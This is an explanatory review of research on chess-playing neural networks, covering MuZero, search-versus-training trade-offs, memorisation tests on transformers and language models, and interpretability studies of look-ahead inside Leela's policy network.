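The function $h$ turns the observed board $o$ into a list of numbers, $s^0$. The function $g$ takes such a list and an imagined move $a^k$, and produces the list for the next position, along with any immediate reward $r^k$ (which matters in video games). The function $f$ takes each list and gives move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The tree search is similar to AlphaZero's, but it calls $g$ where AlphaZero would apply the rules.

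To train these functions, the researchers took stretches of real games, ran $g$ on five successive moves, and adjusted all the functions so that the predictions matched the search's visit counts and the game's result. The lists only had to support good predictions of moves and results. They did not have to look like a chessboard, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess when both used 800 simulations per move. In Go, the researchers also tested both programs with longer searches. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at up to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second, so its learned model remained useful in searches much larger than those used in training.

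A self-taught language model would not need an outside simulator to plan, because a network can learn from experience to predict consequences accurately enough, as MuZero did. But the procedure that used MuZero's predictions to compare moves was still code, so MuZero doesn't show that a network can learn to search.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero still played Atari video games well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves directly from the network's probabilities. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". When they trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man by a method without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But Atari games need less precise calculation than chess, and extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari.

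### The network with and without search

Chess endgames allow a more exact comparison, because tablebases give the right answer for every position. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was fine. They used two networks from the same self-play run, an early one from soon after the random start and a strong one from much later. Both were older than the Leela transformer that Jenner and colleagues examined. Each network played once from its move probabilities alone and once with 400 simulations of tree search. Added up over the nine endgames they report, about 20.7 million positions, the mistakes were:

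| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes. But the strong network without search also made far fewer mistakes than the early network with it. Training had given it more than 400 simulations could give a beginner. (The endgame of queen against rook was a slight exception.)

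Some of the network's mistakes show what the search contributes. In one position, one queen move wins and another only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 0.107 against 0.097. But its value output was 0.35 for the position after the winning move and 0.01 for the position after the drawing move. The network therefore ranked the two positions correctly once it received them as inputs. The search supplied those inputs, and after a few simulations the winning move was ahead.

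Search can also make the choice of move worse when the network's value output is wrong and the search is too shallow to correct the error. In another position, the network correctly favoured a winning pawn move by a small margin over a king move that draws. But its value output rated the king move higher, so the search preferred that move at every setting up to 1,600 simulations. The tree became deep enough to find the win at around 2,200 simulations, and Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 on. In a third case, the network also made the mistake without search, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it.

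Endgames with so few pieces are unusual in chess. Their lines of play are simpler than those of a crowded middlegame, and the strong network was close to perfect in them before any search. In positions with more pieces, the network alone is probably further from perfect.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search training can replace. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex with AlphaZero's method, saved them at many stages of training, and had them play while searching between 1 and 512 positions per move. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, an agent that needs to search 225 positions per move could play equally well without search after a hundred times as much training.

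Jones was surprised that the trade was so favourable, since a search only has to find a good move in one position while training has to improve play in all of them. He thinks this difference also explains the trade. Search during play takes little compute for any one move, but the program has to repeat it at every move, while the compute used in training serves every position the network will meet.

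The training in Jones's experiment always included a search of 64 positions per move. A network with ten times the training had usually also learned from many more searches, so the trade shows that much of the planning can happen before the game starts, not that a network can do without any planning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how Neumann and Gros found similarly regular gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games. Nobody has established Jones's exchange rate for chess, where perfect play is unknown and the number may be quite different.

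## Does strong play without book positions rule out memorised knowledge?

Strong play without book positions does not rule out memorised knowledge. Without books, a network can't copy human moves, but it can still store positions from its own games and the moves that worked in them. It can also store patterns that apply to new positions, like the pawn-blocking pattern in Morphy's problem. Stored positions could explain its play in the opening, and stored patterns could explain much of the rest.

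### Openings from self-play

AlphaZero learned standard openings without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied its network without the search, using copies saved during a million training steps, each of which adjusts the weights on a batch of 4,096 positions. Their longer 2021 preprint of the same title follows the openings in detail.

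At the start, the network gave each of White's 20 possible first moves about the same probability. It learned the rough value of the pieces between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, and familiar openings appeared between steps 25,000 and 60,000. For example, Black has four popular replies when White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, and their combined probability rose from 20% to 80% in that period.

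McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. Twenty equally likely moves give 4.32 bits. After a million steps, three training runs had come down to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, about as much variety as a free choice among seven or eight moves. Human openings developed in the opposite direction. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800 the figure is only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone started with the king's pawn, and by the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87. So AlphaZero did not retrace human history, although it arrived at many of the same moves.

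AlphaZero's choices in one opening, the Ruy Lopez, look a lot like habit. Black's two main replies are the Berlin Defence, which develops a knight, and a pawn move that attacks White's bishop. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the replies, so a player who compared them afresh would have little reason to prefer either so strongly. Each network had probably learned to favour whichever move did a little better in its earlier games.

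Self-play gives a network many chances to memorise such replies. The original AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, so a line that occurs in one game in a thousand would have come up 44,000 times. Kaufman's remark that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book seems fair.

The network also learned the kind of general knowledge that chess books teach. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from the number of pieces on each side. As training went on, the piece values in the formula approached the ones that beginners learn. Material became useful for predicting the evaluation before king safety and mobility did. Kramnik saw a similar order in games between saved versions of the network. The version from training step 16,000 often lost material in exchanges, while the one from step 64,000 was better than earlier versions at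 judging attacks on the king.

Some of AlphaZero's knowledge seems to be new to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and describes a test of whether four leading grandmasters could learn new concepts from example positions. This is good evidence that AlphaZero did not copy people, but it could still have memorised what it discovered.

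### What a pretrained model has already read

A pretrained language model can already be good at predicting human moves before self-play begins. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that predict human players' moves in online games, excluding the first ten moves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, a network built specifically for this task.

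Researchers could compare such a model's openings before and after self-play, but a change would only show that self-play had altered which openings it plays. The new openings could also come from text it was trained on before self-play.

### High ratings without search

Playing strength is also poor evidence of how a network chooses its moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe the transformer with the Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The researchers took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish score the legal moves, spending a twentieth of a second on each. A single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The transformer, which has 270 million weights, learned to predict these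 scores. During play, a simple program ran it on every legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted score.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain the result, because almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data. They have good evidence that the network did not rely on stored positions. Only 1.3% of their 10,000 test puzzles started from a position in the training data, and that data contained 57 scores for every weight in the network. They also removed duplicates, so the network saw even the most common opening positions only a handful of times. A smaller version of the network solved 83% of puzzles when trained without duplicates, but 50% when positions repeated as often as they do in real games.

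None of this rules out stored patterns. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but their tests compare only outputs. A network could predict Stockfish's scores well by recognising features of a position that usually go with a high or low score, without following any line of play.

The puzzle results show that we can't tell from a score alone whether a system searched a tree. The transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles. AlphaZero, with 400 simulations of tree search per move, solved 95.6%. Leela's value network solved 95.9% when a program used it to score the position after each legal move and looked no further.

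A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, pointed out that the rating of 2,895 came from fewer than 200 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot, and who may be unusual. Against other bots the same network was rated only 2,299. The network also had some help from Stockfish, because it had learned to give every forced mate the same top score and so could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. When its five best moves all looked at least 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, the program let Stockfish choose among them.

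One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people, and the critic accepted that it was as good as described. Another commenter noted that the claim should cover only blitz, because people play better with more time and this network does not. The gap of about 600 points between the network's ratings against people and against bots remains unexplained, though Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings are poorly matched, that people resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

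Monroe and colleagues later trained a transformer with 191 million weights on games that Leela had played against itself. With a single forward pass per move, it was rated 2,374 on a scale that puts the 2024 transformer at 2,299, and it used less than a fiftieth of that transformer's computation. Its rating rose to 2,466 when a program used it to score the position after every legal move. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero with 400 simulations was rated 2,470. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but a network without tree search now seems to play about as well as AlphaZero did with a short search.

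The new network's training data contained no human games, so it satisfies the ban on books. But Leela played the training games by examining 600 positions before each move, and the network learned to predict the moves that this search favoured. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that the type of network guiding the search hardly mattered. They suggest that the strength of the player, with search included, matters much more. This is what we would expect if the new network had stored many of the search's conclusions, though it could also have learned to do some searching itself.

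### A small model that solves puzzles

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) used a very small language model, KinGPT, to question what puzzle scores show. KinGPT has 25 million weights, reads text one character at a time, and learned only from pairs of a position and its best move. One version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions from Lichess. Tang tested it on 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves, which contain 600 positions where the solver has to move. It found a best move in 81.7% of those positions.

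ChessGPT, a 3-billion-weight model trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found only 27.9%, or 58.7% when given ten attempts at each position. Stockfish at its weakest setting, which searches but makes deliberate errors, found 79.3%. A second version of KinGPT, trained on some engine games as well as puzzles, did slightly better than the first. On a wider range of puzzles, it scored 70.3%, against 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-weight model that writes out its reasoning. This comparison is less exact because C1-4B's test puzzles were not public and Tang had to draw a new sample.

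A third version was trained only on positions from games between Stockfish and weakened copies of itself. It found the best move in 2.2% of the test positions, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal moves. Tang takes this as a sign that training on game positions may not easily produce skill at puzzles.

That result may not count against self-play, because the datasets differed in size as well as source. The engine games supplied only 54,681 positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzles did. The network processed 25 billion characters in training, or more than 450,000 for each position. A position and its move take up fewer than 100 characters, so the network must have gone over the same examples thousands of times, which would encourage it to memorise them. Leela's networks have learned from far more self-play games, and the one that Ruoss and colleagues tested solved 88.6% of their puzzles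 from its move probabilities alone.

Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern-matching. KinGPT could not have recalled the exact test positions, because Tang removed them all from the training data. The filter caught only identical positions, so very similar ones may have remained. Even so, narrow generalisation seems a better description than memorisation, because KinGPT learned regularities from millions of puzzles and applied them to new ones.

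Puzzles also come with a hint. The solver knows that there is a decisive move, and it is often a check or a sacrifice. A network could learn to prefer forcing moves and do well on puzzles, but play badly in a quiet position where nothing is decisive. Tang describes KinGPT as unable to generalise beyond puzzles, but the reported tests all use puzzles, so nobody knows how narrow its skill is. (The paper also pairs general-purpose models with an outside checker, which is closer to calling an engine.)

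### Unfamiliar positions

A more direct way to look for stored knowledge is to move away from the training data and see what happens. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size as the 2024 transformer on Stockfish's best moves from the same positions. Beforehand they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when pawns promote, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then tested the network on them and on stranger ones:

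| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with shuffled pieces | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network applied the rules of movement to positions well beyond those it had learned from. It also completely solved 54.7% of puzzles with extra pieces, close to its 58.8% on ordinary ones. Some of its frequent disagreement with Stockfish in the shuffled starting positions is harmless, since several first moves are usually good. But on the boards full of knights, its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

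The shuffled starts come from Chess960, a form of chess that randomises the order of the pieces behind the pawns and so makes memorised openings largely useless. In 959 such positions, the network advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 72% of the time. Stockfish did so 28% of the time and chose from a much wider range of moves. The network seems to have carried habits from ordinary chess into positions where they were less justified.

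Mészáros and colleagues also ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Their network scored 61% in ordinary chess but only 36% in Chess960, a drop of about 200 rating points relative to the field. Unfamiliar first moves can't be the whole explanation, because full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network scored 15%. Black wins Horde by capturing all the pawns, and the network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although it had never trained for that goal.

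On Lichess, the network had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1,571) as in ordinary fast games (1,550). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and so play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. This is plausible, but the ratings come from separate pools with about 100 games in each, and the average opponent was rated 2,041 in Chess960 and 1,572 in ordinary chess. The tournaments are better evidence, although the network was still a fairly weak player, and one of master strength might adapt better.

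Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, ran a similar test on general-purpose language models. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions that arise after ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database
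- boards with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

Each model received the position as text and had to name the best move. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The GPT-5 rows use moves written as a pair of squares, and the other rows use ordinary chess notation.

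| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

All the models got worse as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues rely most on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position, whereas good moves may be harder to find in unfamiliar ones. Leela, which they ran with a search of two seconds per move, made no illegal moves. But its average loss varied from about 4 to 54 depending on the kind of position, so difficulty probably explains part of the decline in the models' move quality.

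Most of the illegal moves came in positions where the side to move was in check and had to respond to it. Such positions made up 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the common openings. Even in positions without check, the share of illegal moves by GPT-4o, an older model, still rose from 33% after random moves to 52% with random placement. The researchers did not compare the models with human players. People would probably also choose worse moves on such boards, but it is hard to imagine a competent player breaking the rules in half of them.

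Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much per move in random placements as in common openings, and with moderate reasoning about 25 times as much. But the ratio grew largely because the loss in common openings had become so small. The difference in loss between random placements and common openings fell by almost two thirds, from 782 to 278 in the table, and illegal moves in random placements fell from 65% to 12%. Reasoning clearly helped with unfamiliar positions, though play there remained worse than in familiar ones. The tests took place between September 2025 and March 2026, so newer models may do better.

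The specialised network made legal moves 90% of the time on its strangest boards, which suggests that transformers don't inevitably make frequent illegal moves. It had trained on over 500 million chess positions in a fixed format, while chess was only a small part of the general-purpose models' training. A model that learned from millions of its own games would be closer to the specialised network in this respect. It would also be easier to test, because researchers who trained it from random weights could keep a record of every game and test it only on positions that never occurred. Pleiss and colleagues had to guess what was in the companies' training data.

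Weaker play in strange positions would not prove that such a model relied on patterns alone. A network that searches internally still needs learned judgements to score the positions it considers, and these may be wrong on an unusual board, as they were in some of Leela's endgames. Good play in strange positions would not prove that the model searches either, because some patterns apply very widely. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained usually made legal moves on boards with up to 15 knights, but knowing how a knight moves does not require looking ahead.

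## Does a network trained on self-play look ahead before it moves?

Several researchers have examined the inside of Leela's policy network, because how a network plays on unfamiliar boards doesn't reveal whether it looks ahead. They found that it looks ahead in some difficult positions. Its activations contain information about a move that the player will make later, and disrupting that information often makes the network miss the right move now. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the network uses a general procedure or a large stock of patterns that each span several moves.

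### Why Leela is a good test

Leela learned from self-play games and plays well with one forward pass per move, without a search program or written analysis. Any look-ahead in this mode has to take place inside the network. In this mode, it also solves many puzzles that people solve by looking ahead. Monroe and colleagues report that their Leela transformer solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 82.1% for an older non-transformer Leela network of similar size.

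The network's layout also helps. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every layer has a separate list of 768 numbers for each square. The score for a move depends only on the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store information about later moves on the squares of those moves too. They knew which later move to look for because chess engines can supply the best line from almost any position, while people who study language models rarely have a comparable reference.

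The version of Leela studied had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so look-ahead in this network would not show that self-play can produce look-ahead without a search to copy.

### Following one line of play

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. A network could solve many of these from patterns, so the researchers discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with only 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network to represent a solution it misses. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was only one likely continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total.

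In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. A stripped-down version of the idea looks like this, with White to move:

```
8   . . . . . r . k
7   . . . . . . p p
6   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . . N . . .
4   . . B R . . . .
3   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . K .
```

    a b c d e f g h
```

White's knight gives check from g6. Black's king can't go to g8, because White's bishop covers that square, so the only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook mates from h4. Before the knight moves, h4 is empty, and the knight's move doesn't involve that square. If the network's choice of that first move still depended heavily on h4, look-ahead would be a natural explanation.

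The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies some of a network's activations from one input into its run on another. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. The change had to cut Leela's probability for that move to less than 10% while barely affecting the weak network, which excluded obvious changes such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's probability for the winning move fell sharply, its choice had depended on information in the replaced activations.

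They measured the effect in log odds. For a move with probability $p$, this is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a fall of 1 has the same meaning whether the move started out likely or unlikely. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect on any of the 61 squares that had no special role in the puzzle. Even though they picked the most sensitive square each time, the average fall was only 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

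The important square changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the square the researchers had altered, which was the only difference between the two inputs. In the middle layers it was h4, the landing square of the later move, and in the last layers it was g6, the landing square of the first move, where the network's answer comes from. Some process therefore seemed to carry information from h4 to g6.

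Leela is a transformer, so it moves information between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information it carries from one square to another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in one layer-12 head, L12H12, was the one from the later move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers then used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it contributes. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together usually had much less effect.

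Other heads appear to help the network work out what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights match how a particular type of piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the later move put a rook on h4, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from h4, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but not what the rook would attack from its new square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

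Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the later move from the activations. It gives each square $y$ a probability of being the landing square,

$$\Pr(y) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_t\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the list of numbers for square $y$, $h_t$ is the list for the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. On puzzles it had not trained on, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights managed 15%. That is still better than picking one of 64 squares blindly, presumably because a random network also passes on some information about where the pieces are.

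Jenner told Filan that he would not trust the probe on its own. Interfering with the direction it had found in the activations harmed Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The patching and ablation results are the main evidence, because they show that particular pieces of information affect the move. However, they need more interpretation than the probe, because they show that a square matters but not exactly what the network stores there.

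The effects also varied between puzzles, and some puzzles showed none. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just moved, as in the example, compared with 47% before filtering. Most effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture, and in those puzzles the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. The study may therefore describe how Leela handles sacrifices better than it describes how Leela handles tactics in general.

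Look-ahead should also be easiest to find in positions that Leela solves and a much weaker network doesn't. Discussing the paper online, Jenner and colleagues said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens but often makes no difference, because simpler patterns already lead to the right move.

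### Further ahead, and more than one line

Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles and reported that Leela processes information about moves up to the seventh. This counts each player's turn as a move, starting with the one Leela has to choose, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the network's limit.

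Leela seems to use the same parts for near and distant moves. The head L12H12 also carried information back from the player's third and fourth moves. It responded most when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player then moves to a new square. How far ahead this sequence came seemed to matter less. Leela relied on other heads for other sequences. L12H12 was more active when checkmate was near, and L12H17 was more active when it wasn't. In some kinds of puzzle, no head stood out.

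Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares different lines. From four million puzzles, he found 609 in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both moves had a clear continuation. He then patched squares that belonged to only one of the two lines. Disrupting the landing square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

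A comparison should produce this kind of switch. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so weakening one first move will help the others, but here the intervention damaged a later move. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 in each. In the informal test that Jenner described to Filan, interfering with one of two ways to start a mating attack left Leela's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the separate effects would suggest.

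Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with components that separate the activations into thousands of simpler features, then switched features off one at a time. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features carried this information to g6. This supports the earlier finding without relying on a probe trained to find future moves.

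Lin and colleagues also listed the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves. In ordinary positions, only about 7% of all the features listed were on both lists. Switching off a feature for one move mostly affected other features for the same move. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. These results fit a search that examines several moves at once, but a network that matched each move against a separate set of patterns would probably produce similar results.

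A search also has to consider different replies by the opponent, and these experiments barely test this. Cruz used probes to recover the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. This may be because the selected puzzles all had obvious replies. Jenner and colleagues point out that it may also be because hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the first move look any worse. There is some evidence that Leela compares its own moves by what follows them, but not that it looks for the reply that would refute each one.

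### Or patterns that span several moves?

p.b., who doubts that Leela searches, thinks it may have learned patterns that include future moves. In the knight sacrifice, the pattern would begin with a king in the corner, a covered escape square and a rook that can reach the open file. At first a network with this pattern would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work. For example, if Black also had a bishop on d2, it could drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. If Black had a knight on g2, it could capture the rook on h4. Over many games the network could learn these exceptions one by one.

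Such a network would need information about h4 to tell whether the pattern applied, so patching h4 or cutting the connection between h4 and g6 would harm its play too. p.b. therefore argues that the experiments can't distinguish look-ahead from patterns, because both need the same information and differ in how the network produces it. The difference would appear in new situations. If no training game had included a bishop that dropped back to stop this mate, a network with only patterns would play the sacrifice anyway, while one that looked ahead could find the block by combining what it had learned about bishops and checks.

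This is a good objection to the patching result alone. It is less convincing against the evidence from the attention heads because, as Jenner replied, the same heads are at work in a wide range of positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 is used for both near and distant moves strengthens that reply, since a network that had learned each tactic separately would have no obvious need for shared parts. But patterns can share parts too, and p.b. accepts that Leela has general circuits for things like checking whether a bishop can reach a square. Cruz says he can't tell whether he found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

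p.b. also ran a test of his own, using Leela's value output. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating attack because it has found the mate, it should also rate the position as winning. If it chooses the move because such moves are often good, its evaluation might stay low.

He collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design problems so that the solution is hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. After he removed problems with invented rules and checked solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of these, White is already winning and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. He therefore kept the 1,895 problems in which only one move wins.

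Leela chose the winning move in just over half of the mate puzzles. It solved deep mates more often than short ones. Its predicted chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and around 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the prediction fell to about zero, even though White had a forced win and Leela had picked the move that starts it. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles, though he allowed that it might contribute occasionally.

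Jenner thought the problems were too hard. He suspected that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because it looked natural. His own study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that the weak network could solve. p.b. had considered the same filter, but expected critics to say that he had picked puzzles that transformers are bad at. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but thought p.b. could not use such unusual positions to rule out a larger role.

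Jenner's explanation is plausible, but it means that Leela can get difficult problems right without having worked them out, and that its look-ahead doesn't reach far into unfamiliar positions. The result p.b. found for depth is weak evidence because, as he suggested himself, composers may put more surprising first moves into short problems, where they have fewer moves in which to be clever. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, Lin and colleagues found the pattern he had expected from a network that looks ahead. The newer Leela solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. This doesn't prove that it looks ahead, since longer patterns should also be harder to learn.

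p.b. proposed another test that nobody in the exchange had tried, which was to retrain Leela on help mates. In these problems Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. The pieces move as usual, but most knowledge about good play becomes useless. A network with a general procedure for looking ahead should adapt quickly, while one that relies on patterns would have to learn a new set. Jenner expected Leela to learn help mates faster than a new network would, but mostly because it could reuse simpler knowledge. The two of them might therefore have read the same result differently, and p.b. also thought it would be hard to interpret. Comparing Leela with a network that knows the rules equally well but has shown no sign of look-ahead would make the test more informative.

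### When the network drops the right move

Leela can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (November 2026 version) studies the same network as Jenner and colleagues. The paper uses the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers contributed nothing.

The early layers choose crude moves. In one puzzle, the first choices are queen moves and greedy captures, later layers choose checks, and the winning knight sacrifice appears only at the end. When these partial networks played each other, strength rose by only about 90 Elo points between layers 5 and 10, to 1,082, then by nearly 1,200 over the last four layers, to 2,268. L12H12 is in one of those last four layers, but that doesn't show how much of the gain comes from look-ahead.

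In many puzzles the correct move was the network's top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using much the same filters as the earlier study, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles' solutions ended in checkmate, and around half of those were mates in two. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice. More than three quarters of the correct moves were checks, but in about two thirds of the puzzles the network finally chose a quiet move.

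A correct move in a middle layer could be a coincidence, because a layer that favours checks and captures will find the solution to many puzzles without looking ahead. The researchers therefore repeated the main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the later move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network was still looking ahead in the forgotten puzzles, and this made the correct move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

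The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the scores that an old version of Stockfish gives to features such as the safety of the king. For each layer they calculated

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the layer's probability for move $m$, $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after the move, and $c$ is the score for one feature. A high value for king safety means that the layer favours moves that make the player's own king safer. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

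The researchers then pushed the network's activations the other way, a technique called steering. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats just before the last layer. They chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the recovery.

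Some of this effect may still come from a general bias toward attacking moves. Solutions to puzzles are often sacrifices and checks, so a more aggressive network should score better whether or not it looks ahead. With the same setting, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, and it made mistakes in 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The experiment is good evidence that caution helps suppress the right moves, but 71.7% probably overestimates how often caution alone kept the network from solving a puzzle.

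When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in self-play on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the simulations went to the correct move. Had these positions occurred in training, the network would therefore have learned to prefer that move. It seems instead to have learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually better, and to apply this caution even where it is wrong.

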